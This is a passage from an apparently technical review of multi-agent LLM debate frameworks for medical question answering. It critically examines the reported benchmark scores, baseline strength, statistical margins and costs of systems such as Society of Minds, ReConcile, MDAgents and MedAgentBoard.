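Smit and colleagues used GPT-3.5 because it was cheap enough for a large number of runs. They tested each system on the full MedQA and PubMedQA test sets and on 123 medical questions from MMLU, and they ran most systems in many configurations. Society of Minds alone had twelve: two, three or four agents, two or three rounds, with or without summaries. The table gives the best score of any configuration, with the median in brackets (percent correct):

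| System | MedQA | PubMedQA | MMLU, medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medprompt, reduced | 65 (63) | 77 (77) | 74 (73) |
| Society of Minds | 64 (61) | 74 (71) | 73 (70) |
| Ensemble refinement | 64 (60) | 74 (72) | 76 (74) |
| ChatEval | 60 (60) | 75 (73) | 71 (69) |
| Self-consistency | 60 (60) | 74 (72) | 78 (75) |
| Single agent | 60 (59) | 75 (70) | 76 (72) |
| Multi-Persona | 58 (57) | 70 (69) | 72 (69) |

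On MedQA, Medprompt's one-point lead over Society of Minds is well within the unpaired margin of error of almost 4 points, but its leads over self-consistency and Multi-Persona exceed that margin. Because the MMLU sample is so small, each score has a margin of error of plus or minus 7 to 9 points, so the order of the systems in that column is very weak evidence of which is better.

Xiong and colleagues got 65.0% on the same MedQA questions from one zero-shot chain-of-thought call to GPT-3.5, which equals the best score among the seven systems here. They may have used a different release of the model, but their result suggests that the single-agent baseline here could have been stronger.

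Spending more on debate did little to raise accuracy. Society of Minds with three agents and two rounds scored 63% on MedQA for $23.48. A third round raised the cost to $35.27 and left the score at 63%. Medprompt's best run cost $19.10. For both systems, these figures work out at almost exactly $0.003 per call, with only a small surcharge for the longer debates. They therefore reflect the number of calls, which makes debate look cheaper than it would if cost were based on tokens.

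The three tests from outside medicine were supposed to suit debate because they reward step-by-step argument. Debate did no better on them, but two of the three could hardly have shown a difference. The trick arithmetic set had shrunk to 50 two-option questions, and every system's best score fell between 48% and 56%, about what guessing would produce. On GPQA, a set of very hard four-option science questions, best scores fell between 26% and 33%. GPT-3.5 had too little knowledge of the material for the way its answers were organized to matter much.

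### Choosing the settings fairly

Reporting only the best score favors systems with many settings. If twelve configurations each have a true accuracy of 60%, and their measured scores vary independently with a standard error of 1.4 points (about right for MedQA), the highest score will average 62.2%. The highest of three would average 61.2%, and a single configuration would average 60%. In practice the inflation is smaller, because all the configurations answer the same questions and their scores are partly correlated. But the settings also differ in real ways, and choosing the best one after seeing the test scores amounts to tuning on the test. On MedQA, the best Society of Minds run beat that system's median by 3 points, while the best and median scores for self-consistency were the same.

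Smit and colleagues chose each system's settings using other datasets. For MedQA, they used the configuration with the highest average score on PubMedQA and MMLU, and they did the same for each of the other tests. Self-consistency and Medprompt scored highest across the three medical datasets, where every system except Multi-Persona beat the single agent. Outside medicine, only Multi-Persona and self-consistency beat it.

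This is a better guide than the table of best scores because it doesn't depend on one lucky run, and because a hospital that adopts a debate system has to fix the number of agents and rounds before it knows the answers. On this evidence, anyone who wanted a dependable method for medical questions in 2024 should have sampled several answers and taken the most common one.

The paper also concludes that debate may not be inherently worse but is more sensitive to its settings and harder to tune. Its results support this only in part. The systems whose scores varied most were ensemble refinement, self-consistency and the single agent, none of which uses debate. Prompts explain much of that variation. In an earlier set of runs, a vote over five answers scored 53% on MedQA with solved examples but no reasoning, 54% with a zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt, and 59% with solved examples that included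 reasoning.

The study tested Society of Minds only with the zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt, without the solved examples, and in those earlier runs it scored between 57% and 61% on MedQA. That beat the five-answer vote with roughly the same prompt by 3 to 7 points, and the debate with the fewest calls used four. This is the study's best evidence for Society of Minds, but the advantage didn't hold on PubMedQA, where the vote scored 78% and the debates 72% to 77%. These runs don't show how debate would have done if the agents had been given good solved examples.

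Other researchers have since reached similar conclusions about debate in general. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, tested five frameworks on nine benchmarks and found that they did not consistently beat simpler single-agent methods, even with more computation. Researchers have given less attention to debate settings. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, found that most researchers use the same few design choices out of convention and have not compared them systematically. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say that inconsistent test conditions still prevent fair comparisons among debate methods.

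### Telling the devil to agree

Multi-Persona was the only system whose debate made its answers worse. Averaged over all the datasets, its final answers were less accurate than the first answer the angel gave. For Society of Minds the final answers were much better than the first agent's opening answer, and for ChatEval slightly better. (Part of that gain may be voting under another name, since an agent that reads three answers and adopts the commonest one will also improve.)

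Smit and colleagues blamed the devil, which has to contradict the angel even when the angel is right. In an invented but plausible example, the angel is right on 60 of 100 medical questions, so the devil is wrong on those 60. On the other 40, the devil has three options left and picks the right one half the time, or on 20 questions. If the judge picks the right side three times in four, it keeps 45 of the angel's correct answers and gains 15 from the devil, for a total of 60. That is the same score the angel gets without a debate, and a less accurate judge would lower it.

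The same devil helps on trick arithmetic, where the first answer is usually wrong. If the angel is right on only 26 of 100 questions and the devil finds the right answer to half of the other 74, a judge that tosses a coin gets about 32 right. In 200 translation debates, a GPT-3.5 judge chose the second speaker, who contradicts the first, 104 times and the first speaker 87 times. With GPT-4 in every role, the split was 124 to 67. Liang and colleagues think this preference contributed to their gains. It would probably lower scores on a licensing exam, where the first answer is more often right than wrong.

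Smit and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt telling an agent to agree with the other agents a set percentage of the time, and they varied that percentage. At 90%, Multi-Persona went from last to first on MedQA among the systems tested, ahead of Medprompt. According to *DebateLLM*, the group's public code library, the gain was about 15% for Multi-Persona and about 5% for Society of Minds. The 90% setting also worked with GPT-4 as the base model, but not with Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral.

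This is an impressive change for one sentence, but Smit and colleagues found the 90% setting on MedQA and also reported the record on MedQA, a weakness that the cross-dataset test avoided. They did not search for a better sentence for Medprompt or self-consistency in the same way. The setting also worked with GPT-4, which makes pure luck less likely, but that result comes from the same exam. The Mixtral result is a reminder that "agree 90% of the time" is an instruction, not a measured rate. A model does not track how often it has agreed, and two models may respond to the sentence quite differently.

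### Whether the tuned version is still a debate

A devil agent that nearly always agrees seems to contribute nothing. If so, the tuning only switched off a harmful part of the system, and the angel agent alone would give the same result with much less compute.

The scores don't fit that explanation completely. If the devil always agreed, the judge would have only one answer to approve, and the system would score about the same as a single agent, at most 60% or so on MedQA. To pass Medprompt's 65%, the tuned system had to correct at least five more of the angel's answers per hundred questions than it changed from right to wrong. If the devil dissented on only ten questions in a hundred, more than half of its objections must have turned a wrong answer into a right one. That would be a remarkably high success rate, so it's more likely that the devil dissented more often than the prompt suggests,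 or that the judge changed some answers on its own.

Something in the exchange between agents seems to have helped, but it looks more like review than debate. One agent answers, a second checks the answer and objects only when it sees a reason to, and a third decides. Ensemble refinement works similarly and has no adversary. Smit and colleagues did not run some simple experiments that would help test this. They could have set agreement to 100%, or replaced the devil with a second agent that answers without seeing the first, and compared both with a vote over three independent answers. Without those comparisons, the existing results are evidence that some kind of second look helps, but only weak evidence that argument between agents improves medical answers.

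Their logs contain weak evidence in debate's favour. In the more accurate runs, more agents tended to change their answers, and except in Society of Minds they also tended to finish in closer agreement. But agreement is a poor target in itself. *Diagnostic Study of LLM Multi-Agent Debates* warns that if agents agree out of sycophancy, or because one of them dominates, optimizing for consensus makes the problem worse. Du and colleagues had already seen agents settle on a wrong answer and confidently affirm it. They also got better results from prompts that made the agents more stubborn. This does not contradict the 90% finding, because agents in Society of Minds were already inclined to give way, whereas the devil was instructed never to. Liang and colleagues wanted disagreement, but found that requiring it on every point did not give the best translations.

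Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, describe a failure at each end of this scale. Agents that compete send misleading messages to win, and agents that seek consensus drop useful disagreements. On this account, the best level of agreement should lie in between. Judging by the arithmetic above, it seems to depend on how often the first answer is right. If so, it would vary with both the exam and the base model, and a clinic would have to find it again whenever either changed.

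Theory also gives a reason to doubt that identical agents gain much from debate. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues cite work showing that debate doesn't change the expected share of correct answers when the agents are alike and all update their beliefs in the same way. Society of Minds comes close to meeting these conditions, but Multi-Persona doesn't meet them, because its agents have different roles and a judge decides.

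If debate works best on an exam when the devil's advocate agent usually agrees, most calls to that agent waste money. *iMAD* (2025) tries to reduce this waste. It notes that most debate systems use three to five times as many tokens as a single agent, often on questions the single agent has already answered correctly, and that debate sometimes replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. Its method examines the single agent's response first and starts a debate only when one seems likely to help.

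## ReConcile and MDAgents: mixed models and adaptive teams, 2024

The debates that Smit and colleagues tested used several copies of one model and put every question through the same procedure. ReConcile instead has different base models discuss a question, in the hope that they will make different mistakes. MDAgents varies the procedure by first grading how complex a question is, then giving simple questions to one agent and harder ones to a team. In *MDAgents*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2024) tested both frameworks on medical questions, along with MedAgents and a dozen other methods, and reported that MDAgents scored best on seven of ten benchmarks.

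### How ReConcile reaches an answer

*ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023) used three models, OpenAI's ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude 2. Each model reads the question and gives an answer, a step-by-step explanation and a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the answers differ, each model gets a prompt that groups the answers, lists the explanations and confidence scores behind each one, and asks for a new answer. The discussion ends when the models agree or after three rounds.

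The prompt also includes examples of explanations that have changed a model's answer. Chen and colleagues collected four per model by finding questions that the model got wrong at first and then got right after reading an explanation written by a person. Bard and Claude 2, for example, see ChatGPT's four examples, which are meant to show them what sort of argument persuades ChatGPT.

A weighted vote decides the final answer. Language models tend to give high confidence scores whatever the question, so the program converts the scores to more widely spread weights before counting the votes. A score of 1.0 counts as a full vote, 0.9 or more as 0.8 of a vote, 0.8 or more as 0.5, anything else above 0.6 as 0.3, and the rest as 0.1. Suppose two models answer "chlamydia" with a confidence of 0.75 each, and the third answers "syphilis" with 0.95. Chlamydia gets 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 votes and syphilis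 gets 0.8, so syphilis wins even though only one model chose it. If the first two models had each given a score of 0.85, chlamydia would have won by 1.0 to 0.8.

### What ReConcile gained outside medicine

Chen and colleagues tested ReConcile on seven datasets: two on common sense, three on maths, one on date calculations and one on whether one sentence follows from another. None is medical, so every medical score for ReConcile comes from later studies. Most of the tests had 100 questions and were run at least three times.

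On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning from everyday knowledge, ReConcile scored 79.0%. Claude 2, the best of the three models, scored 73.7% alone, and three copies of Claude 2 in a debate scored 71.3%. On the date problems, the scores were 86.7%, 78.7% and 75.3%, in the same order. Chen and colleagues repeated both tests on the full datasets and found leads of similar size, so a lucky choice of questions doesn't explain ReConcile's leads.

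The ReConcile paper also gave self-consistency about as many calls as ReConcile, which was unusually careful for 2023, but ran it only on ChatGPT. On the date problems, a vote over nine ChatGPT answers scored 70.3%, 8 points below a single Claude 2 answer and 16 points below ReConcile. Much of ReConcile's lead there may come from having Claude 2 in the team. On GSM8K, the grade-school maths set, the nine-answer vote scored 85.7% and ReConcile 85.3%. A vote over several Claude 2 answers would have been a harder test, but the paper does not include one.

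The same problem affects the experiment that Chen and colleagues rely on most. When they replaced all three models with copies of ChatGPT, the StrategyQA score fell from 79.0% to 72.2%, a larger drop than removing any other component caused. They attribute the drop to the loss of variety, but ChatGPT was the weakest of the three models on this test, so the change also removed the better models. Using three copies of Claude 2 would have separated the two effects.

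Before any discussion, the weighted vote among the three models scored 74.3% on StrategyQA, barely above Claude 2 alone. That fits Kohli's later finding that different models make many of the same mistakes. One round of discussion raised the score to 77.0% and a second to 79.0%, while a third added nothing. The gain of almost five questions in 100 therefore came from the discussion rather than from pooling three opinions. This is better evidence for discussion than anything in Smit and colleagues' medical tests, though it rests on a small sample.

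ReConcile also depended on human explanations, which it used as persuasive examples. Without them, it scored 74.5% on StrategyQA, about the same as the vote over nine ChatGPT answers (74.7%). A hospital would have to write or find such explanations before using the method.

A stronger model can apparently do better when teamed with weaker ones. With GPT-4 in the team, ReConcile scored 87.7% on StrategyQA, compared with 75.6% for GPT-4 alone. But three copies of GPT-4 in a plain debate scored 83.7%, so about two-thirds of the improvement was possible without mixing different models.

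### How MDAgents handles a question

Kim and colleagues presented MDAgents at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. They modelled it on how hospitals sort patients, with a general practitioner handling routine complaints and referring the others.

An agent called the moderator reads the question and grades its complexity as low, moderate or high. The prompt defines the grades by who could answer. A question is low if a general physician could answer it without much help, moderate if the physician would consult other specialists, and high if it would take specialists from several departments. A second agent, the recruiter, then chooses the doctors, and the rest of the procedure depends on the grade:

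- For a low grade, the recruiter calls one doctor. This agent sees three solved examples and answers, and its answer is final.
- For a moderate grade, the recruiter assembles a team of specialists. In each round, every agent reads the others' opinions, says whether it wants to talk to a colleague and, if so, to which one, and sends that colleague a short argument. If the team still disagrees at the end of the round, the moderator gives each agent feedback and another round begins, up to a fixed limit. A decision-maker then reads the whole conversation and answers.
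- For a high grade, the recruiter sets up a series of teams, beginning with an initial assessment team and ending with a final review team. The lead clinician of each team directs a written report, and the decision-maker answers from the collected reports.

Kim and colleagues illustrate the grades with MedQA questions that a doctor had classified. The example graded low asks which signalling protein causes the wasting in a man with stomach cancer. The one graded high describes a 63-year-old woman with double vision, a drooping right eyelid and a wide right pupil that hardly reacts to light, and asks for the next test. A neurologist in a hospital might well call in an eye specialist, but answering the exam question takes only one textbook association. These signs suggest that an aneurysm is pressing on a nerve, so she needs a scan of the blood vessels in her head. The moderator has to grade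 the exam question, which can be simple even when the case is complex to manage.

### The reported scores

The main experiment used GPT-4 and 50 questions per dataset. An appendix gives results for a cheaper model, GPT-4o mini, on 100 questions per dataset and on the full MedQA test set (percent correct):

| Method | MedQA, GPT-4, 50 questions | PubMedQA, GPT-4, 50 questions | MedQA, GPT-4o mini, 100 questions | PubMedQA, GPT-4o mini, 100 questions | MedQA, GPT-4o mini, 1,273 questions |
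|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 75.0 | 61.5 | 75 | 54 | 71.5 |
| Few-shot CoT | 82.5 | 57.6 | 78 | 50 | 76.6 |
| Few-shot CoT-SC | 83.9 | 58.7 | 79 | 51 | 77.2 |
| Medprompt | 82.4 | 51.8 | 79 | 58 | – |
| Majority vote of agents | 80.6 | 72.2 | 79 | 68 | 76.3 |
| MedAgents | 79.1 | 69.7 | 80 | 69 | – |
| ReConcile | 81.3 | 79.7 | 83 | 70 | 80.2 |
| MDAgents | 88.7 | 75.0 | 87 | 71 | 83.6 |

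MDAgents led on MedQA in all three tests. ReConcile led on PubMedQA with GPT-4, and MDAgents led there by one question with GPT-4o mini.

MDAgents came first on seven of the ten benchmarks in the main experiment. These were MedQA, MedBullets (licensing-exam questions posted online), two sets of artificial patient records and three sets of questions about medical images. It missed first place on JAMA, a set of difficult published cases, by 0.1 points. MIT Media Lab describes an earlier version that came first on five of seven benchmarks. One of those seven, MedMCQA, is not among the final ten.

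### What 50 questions can show

With 50 questions, each is worth 2 points, so the MedQA lead of 4.8 points over CoT-SC amounts to two or three questions. The unpaired margin of error on that difference is about 13 points. None of the seven winning leads is larger than three questions, and the lead on SymCat, a set of artificial patients, is less than one question. Kim and colleagues describe the improvement as statistically significant but don't name a test.

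The paper reports three runs of every experiment, each with a different random seed, but does not say what the seeds changed. If each seed had drawn 50 new questions, a score near 75% would typically have moved by about 6 points between runs. Zero-shot GPT-4 varied by only 1.3 points on MedQA, and several other scores did not vary at all, so it seems more likely that the questions stayed the same and the seeds changed the models' sampling or the solved examples. In that case, the three runs reduce the noise in the models' answers but provide no more evidence about performance on other questions. Even if the runs did cover 150 different questions, the margin of error on the MedQA lead would still be almost 8 points.

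Some scores also don't fit the stated sample of three runs of 50 questions. An average of 88.7% is possible (133 correct out of 150), but no whole number of correct answers out of 150 gives 83.9% or 75.0%. Some runs must have had a different number of questions, or dropped answers that the scoring program couldn't read.

MDAgents' results across the ten datasets are harder to dismiss than its lead on any one of them. It came first on seven, and if all 15 methods were equally good, a method picked in advance would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of doing at least that well. MDAgents also beat CoT-SC on all ten. Luck with the questions can't explain these results, but better prompts or weak baselines could.

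The pattern does not hold for every base model. Among methods using Google's Gemini-Pro, MDAgents came first on only four of the ten datasets. It scored lower than CoT-SC on four of the five datasets that test diagnosis and clinical reasoning, the kind of task for which Kim and colleagues recommend teams. On SymCat, MDAgents scored 65.0% and CoT-SC scored 92.0%, a difference of 13 or 14 questions.

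The strongest result for MDAgents is in the appendix, which tests GPT-4o mini on all 1,273 MedQA questions in the five-option version. MDAgents scored 6.4 points higher than CoT-SC, about twice the margin of error, and 3.4 points higher than ReConcile, just outside the margin. A lucky sample is therefore unlikely to explain these leads, at least for this model and exam, but the comparison may still have been unfair to the other methods.

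### How strong the baselines were

Kim and colleagues tested ReConcile without its mix of models. Their main results list it as a multi-model method, but they say that GPT-4 played every agent in the group baselines, and their appendix lists ReConcile under single-model methods. Chen and colleagues report that the variety of models contributes most to ReConcile's accuracy. Using only GPT-4 removed that variety but also replaced weaker models, so it is hard to say whether the change raised or lowered the score. The figures of 81.3% and 79.7% measure how well copies of GPT-4 do when they discuss an answer and vote by confidence, not whether different models help one another with medicine. Kim and colleagues describe how they set up two other team frameworks, AutoGen and DyLAN, but don't say whether ReConcile had any persuasive explanations to learn from.

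On MedQA with GPT-4, every team with a fixed procedure scored below CoT-SC. ReConcile came closest, at 81.3% against CoT-SC's 83.9%. AutoGen and DyLAN scored 60.6% and 64.2%, well below GPT-4's zero-shot score of 75.0%. On the full test with GPT-4o mini, ReConcile beat CoT-SC by 3.0 points, which is just within the unpaired margin of error, so their order is uncertain.

The single-model scores on PubMedQA look much too low. Medprompt scored 51.8% in the MDAgents paper, less than the roughly 55% that answering "yes" to every question would score. Nori and colleagues had reported 82.0% for Medprompt on the same benchmark. Kim and colleagues got 58.7% for CoT-SC with GPT-4, while Tang and colleagues had measured about 75%. Chance variation in a sample of 50 questions doesn't explain a 30-point gap.

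Their own majority-vote results suggest that the prompts are the cause. Like CoT-SC, the vote among agents involves no discussion, yet it scored 72.2% on PubMedQA, 13.5 points above CoT-SC. The gap was similar with GPT-4o mini (68% versus 51%). Most of the teams' apparent advantage on PubMedQA was therefore present before any agent had read another's answer. Measured against the vote instead of CoT-SC, MDAgents' lead shrinks from 16.3 points to 2.8, and ReConcile's from 21.0 to 7.5 (about four questions).

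Medprompt also scores lower on MedQA in Kim and colleagues' tests (82.4%) than in Nori and colleagues' (90.2%). The 90.2% is higher than MDAgents' 88.7%, but the two aren't directly comparable. Nori and colleagues used four answer options, while Kim and colleagues describe theirs as the five-option version, which is harder.

### Does adapting the team help?

Kim and colleagues tested whether the grading step matters by giving every question the same complexity grade. On the text-only benchmarks, the system scored 64.2% when every question was graded low, 71.6% when graded moderate, and 65.8% when graded high. It scored 81.2% when the moderator chose the grade, almost ten points more than with the best fixed grade. If this result holds up, choosing the procedure for each question matters far more than having a team.

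The size of the gain is surprising, though. The moderator graded 64% of the text questions as high. If its grades were unrelated to which procedure would answer a question correctly, the mixed system's score would be a weighted average of the three fixed results, between 65% and 68%. To reach 81.2%, the moderator must have been very good at choosing the right procedure for each question.

Kim and colleagues tested this directly on 25 MedQA questions, solving each one ten times at each grade. The moderator picked the grade with the highest success rate about 81% of the time, with a spread of 29 points. This supports their explanation, but the sample is very small and the result depends on how they handled ties. If all three procedures answer a question correctly every time, no grade is wrong, and Kim and colleagues do not say how they counted such questions.

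A comparison with doctors gives no further support. Three physicians graded 50 MedQA questions, and Kim and colleagues compared their majority view with the grades from four models. The correlations were close to zero, ranging from −0.09 to 0.11. But the physicians' majority view was a poor standard for judging the models, because the physicians hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement coefficient was below 0.3, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and its confidence interval included zero. The best procedure for a language model may also differ from the one a hospital would choose. Kim and colleagues class both MedQA and PubMedQA as low-complexity datasets, MedQA because its questions are short and text-only, and PubMedQA because of what they call its binary choice format.

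The fixed grades may also have underperformed. A low grade means one GPT-4 agent with three solved examples, which is close to the few-shot baseline. Yet that baseline averaged 72.2% on the six text datasets in the main experiment, 8 points more than the fixed low grade. It also scored slightly higher than the fixed moderate grade, which had a team discuss every question. The adaptive system still leads few-shot prompting by 9 points, but the experiment provides no evidence that using a team on every question beats a single call.

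Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection in *AI Consilium*. MDAgents changes its whole workflow with the grade, so comparing its single-agent and group modes can't isolate what interaction among agents contributes. They call for controls that use the same compute without interaction.

One of Kim and colleagues' smaller experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of discussion. It tested agents with and without discussion on image questions graded as high complexity. Agents working in sequence scored 39% without discussion and 45% with it, while agents working in parallel scored 56% without it and 59% with it. Discussion added 3 to 6 points, and working in parallel added 14 to 17. The version with discussion presumably used more model calls, and the paper gives no sample size for this test.

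### Calls, dollars and seconds

MDAgents, which adapts its team to the question, used fewer calls than the fixed team in MedAgents but more than CoT-SC. Kim and colleagues counted an average of 9.3 calls per question for MDAgents with three agents, 20.3 for MedAgents with five, and 6.0 for CoT-SC. The accuracy of MDAgents peaked at three agents.

MDAgents could even be cheaper than CoT-SC in dollars. Kim and colleagues estimated that running the full MedQA test on GPT-4 would cost $172 with MDAgents and $55 with a single chain-of-thought answer per question. MDAgents' calls are cheap on average, probably because its teams work without solved examples, which make a prompt long. If CoT-SC's long prompt were billed again for every sample, six calls per question would cost about $330. But many providers can return several samples while processing the prompt only once, which would lower that figure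 considerably. The paper gives no dollar estimate for CoT-SC, so neither method is clearly cheaper.

MDAgents is slow, averaging 15 seconds for questions graded low in complexity, 96 seconds for moderate ones and 226 seconds for high ones. At the reported share of high-complexity questions, an average text question would take two and a half to three minutes, mostly because the agents have to wait for one another.

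The lead author of MDAgents later worked on a much larger comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). It tested single agents and four kinds of team in 260 configurations, with the same prompts, tools and compute budget. Once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks, adding agents tended to lower the score. GPT-4 alone scored far above 45% on MedQA, but the threshold may not apply to exam questions. The study's tasks were jobs such as web browsing and software engineering, in which an early mistake spoils later steps. Kim, Gu and colleagues also note that teams do improve on one-step benchmarks, where a vote can correct individual errors.

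### Gains from review and retrieval

The abstract of *MDAgents* also reports an average improvement of 11.8% from combining the moderator's review with outside medical knowledge. The outside knowledge comes from MedRAG, Xiong and colleagues' toolkit for retrieval, which searches medical texts and adds relevant passages to the prompt. Averaged over all datasets, the scores were as follows:

| Version of MDAgents | Average accuracy | Gain in points |
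|---|---|---|
| Without review or retrieval | 71.8 | – |
| With retrieval | 75.2 | 3.4 |
| With the moderator's review | 77.6 | 5.8 |
| With both | 80.3 | 8.5 |

The 11.8% gain is relative to the starting score and equals 8.5 percentage points. Kim and colleagues call the combination synergistic, but the separate gains add up to 9.2 points, slightly more than the two additions achieved together. The ten scores in the main experiment average 72.0%, close to the version with neither addition, so retrieval probably did not contribute to the MedQA lead. It is less clear whether the main experiment left out the moderator's review, because the description of the standard procedure includes it.

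Both additions can be used without a team. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) tested retrieval on MedQA without agents. Accuracy was 67.2% with no retrieval and 66.0% with 16 retrieved passages. Rewriting the search queries and filtering out unhelpful passages raised it to 76.2%, 9 points above the result with no retrieval. That gain is larger than the one MDAgents got from retrieval, but it comes from a different set-up and a single exam.

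Review has a single-model counterpart called Self-Refine, in which one model criticizes its own answer and then revises it. This doesn't always help. Chen and colleagues found that ChatGPT scored 66.7% on StrategyQA with Self-Refine and 67.3% with a single answer. A moderator that reads several differing opinions has more information than a model rereading its own. Still, in *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025), a retest on hard medical questions, Self-Refine averaged about 3 to 4 points higher than MDAgents in three comparisons and 2.5 points lower in a fourth.

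## MedAgentBoard and other independent retests, 2025

The researchers who reported wins for MedAgents, ReConcile and MDAgents had designed those frameworks and set up the single-model baselines. In 2025, other groups ran the published frameworks on newer base models. Two of these retests used ordinary exam questions, and their results for MDAgents differed sharply. In MedAgentBoard, a large benchmark, MDAgents scored barely higher on MedQA than a single direct answer. In the other, it came first on a Chilean licensing exam.

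### What MedAgentBoard compares

*MedAgentBoard* (Zhu, He and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) tested agent teams on four kinds of medical work: answering questions about text and images, rewriting research for lay readers, predicting deaths and readmissions from hospital records, and analysing clinical data. In most tasks, it compared the teams with both a single language model and a smaller, older kind of model trained for that task.

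Zhu and colleagues used the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 as the base model for text. Unlike a reasoning model, it writes out a long chain of thought only when the prompt asks for one. They drew 200 questions from each exam dataset, four times as many as Kim and colleagues had used in their main experiment, and used the five-option version of MedQA. Their self-consistency baselines typically took five answers per question.

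They adapted four frameworks. In MedAgents, a panel of experts revises a report until all of them approve it. MDAgents grades each question's complexity before choosing a team, and ReConcile has different models discuss a question and then vote. Wang, Zheng and colleagues designed the fourth framework, *ColaCare* (2024), for hospital records.

Each doctor agent in ColaCare works with a separate prediction model trained on patient records. The agent reads the model's risk estimate and the measurements that most influenced that estimate. It then looks up relevant passages in the Merck Manual, a medical reference, and writes a review. A "meta agent" combines the reviews into a report. The doctors then agree or object, with evidence, and the meta agent either revises the report or ends the discussion. With three doctors, this takes at least eight calls. Finally, a small neural network makes the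 prediction from the report and the prediction models' encoding of the records.

The agents in MedAgentBoard work only from text, so the benchmark tests ColaCare's discussion procedure without the trained models. It is also not an independent test of ColaCare, because five of MedAgentBoard's nine authors had worked on that framework.

### Exam questions

Zhu and colleagues report these scores for the two text benchmarks. The first two columns give the percentage of correct answers, and the last gives a language model's rating out of 100 for written answers.

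| Method | MedQA | PubMedQA, multiple choice | PubMedQA, written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 77.50 | 80.60 | 91.23 |
| Few-shot | 76.85 | 77.45 | 89.35 |
| SC | 77.70 | 81.15 | 90.86 |
| CoT | 87.30 | 83.30 | 83.59 |
| CoT-SC | 89.90 | 83.35 | 84.25 |
| MedAgents | 85.25 | 83.85 | 81.63 |
| ColaCare | 84.65 | 83.50 | 81.72 |
| MDAgents | 78.80 | 77.20 | 62.54 |
| ReConcile | 78.00 | 77.85 | 78.21 |

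The CoT-SC vote scored highest on MedQA, 4.65 points (about nine questions out of 200) ahead of MedAgents, the best-scoring team. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is 3.3 points, so the gap is 1.4 standard errors and could easily be chance.

A paired test might show whether the vote did better than MedAgents by more than chance. The vote missed about 20 questions and MedAgents about 29. If MedAgents also missed at least 14 of the vote's 20, the difference would be statistically significant. That much overlap is plausible because both methods use the same base model, but the paper doesn't report the overlap.

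Resampling also adds some noise to the published scores. Zhu and colleagues scored each method on 200 questions drawn at random from their original 200, with repeats allowed. They did this ten times and published the average, which typically differs by up to a point from the score on the original questions. By comparison, MedAgents leads CoT-SC on multiple-choice PubMedQA by half a point, or one question.

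The comparison did not give the methods equal compute, and the paper doesn't report the number of calls or tokens. CoT-SC typically used five calls per question. MedAgents uses about 18 in its original design, so it had more compute unless the adapted version made far fewer calls. It still did not beat CoT-SC on MedQA. A single chain-of-thought answer scored 2 points higher than MedAgents on that benchmark, but this is a difference of only four questions, too small to mean much.

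Most of the single model's gain came from written reasoning. Asking for a chain of thought raised the MedQA score by almost 10 points, while voting over five answers without reasoning raised it by 0.2 points. On yes-or-no questions about radiology images, voting without reasoning scored the same as a single direct answer. A study that compared MedAgents only with a single direct answer, or only with a vote without reasoning, would have found a gain of more than 7 points on MedQA.

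### Did the frameworks lose points in the move?

MDAgents and ReConcile trail CoT-SC on MedQA by 11 to 12 points, well outside the margin of error. Both score within 1.5 points of a direct answer with no reasoning. Their discussions may be useless, but there are signs that the adapted versions didn't work properly.

Kim and colleagues had earlier tested GPT-4o mini on all 1,273 MedQA questions, also with five options. DeepSeek-V3 is the stronger model on this exam, scoring 77.5% zero-shot to GPT-4o mini's 71.5%. Yet MDAgents scored 83.6% with GPT-4o mini and 78.8% with DeepSeek-V3. CoT-SC scored higher with DeepSeek-V3, at 89.9% compared with 77.2%. The drop for MDAgents is within the margin of error, but a framework should gain something from a better base model. Either the MDAgents team's baseline was too weak, or the adaptation in MedAgentBoard harmed the framework, or both.

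A clearer sign is ReConcile's score on PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images. ReConcile got 49.0% of the test's 200 yes-or-no questions right, about what guessing would give. One of its three members, Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max, scored 66.9% when answering directly on its own. Discussion could lower a good member's score somewhat, but a fall to chance looks more like a fault in the software or in how the program read the answers.

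ReConcile also differed from the other methods in its base models. Zhu and colleagues wanted to keep its mix of models, so on text questions they combined DeepSeek-V3 with Qwen-Max and Qwen-VL-Max. They did not report text exam scores for either Qwen model alone. If those models are weaker at MedQA, they could have outvoted DeepSeek-V3 when it was right. Kim and colleagues instead ran ReConcile with copies of a single model, which removed the mix.

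These results are therefore poor evidence against the designs of MDAgents and ReConcile. They do show what a hospital's programmers might get by connecting the published code to a new model. The scores for MedAgents and ColaCare are easier to trust, because both agent teams got most of the benefit that written reasoning gave the single model.

### Written answers to research questions

PubMedQA also has a free-text version, in which the model writes a conclusion instead of choosing yes, no or maybe. A language model rates each answer from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the researchers' own conclusion. Direct answers scored highest, at 91.2, and MedAgents scored almost 10 points lower. The gap is nearly seven standard errors, which is too large to be explained by which questions were sampled.

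MedAgents' lower rating may reflect style more than medical content, though. The judge's instructions penalize "excessive verbosity", and the reference answers are the short conclusions of abstracts. The direct prompt asked for a concise answer. Adding a chain of thought lowered the single model's rating by 7.6 points, even though it had raised the multiple-choice score on the same benchmark by 2.7. MedAgents scored only 2 points below the single model with chain of thought, so most of its deficit appeared without a team, when one model had to reason at length before answering.

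MDAgents scored 62.5, far below everything else, which again suggests a problem with the adaptation. The meaning of a majority vote in the self-consistency rows is unclear, since five written answers will almost never match word for word.

### Where the teams gained on images

The best result for a team was on VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images. On 200 of its yes-or-no questions, MedAgents scored 77.1%, ColaCare 74.1% and CoT-SC 69.6%. MedAgents led CoT-SC by 7.6 points, or 15 questions. This lead is smaller than the unpaired margin of error of 8.6 points, so it is only a little more convincing than the vote's lead on MedQA.

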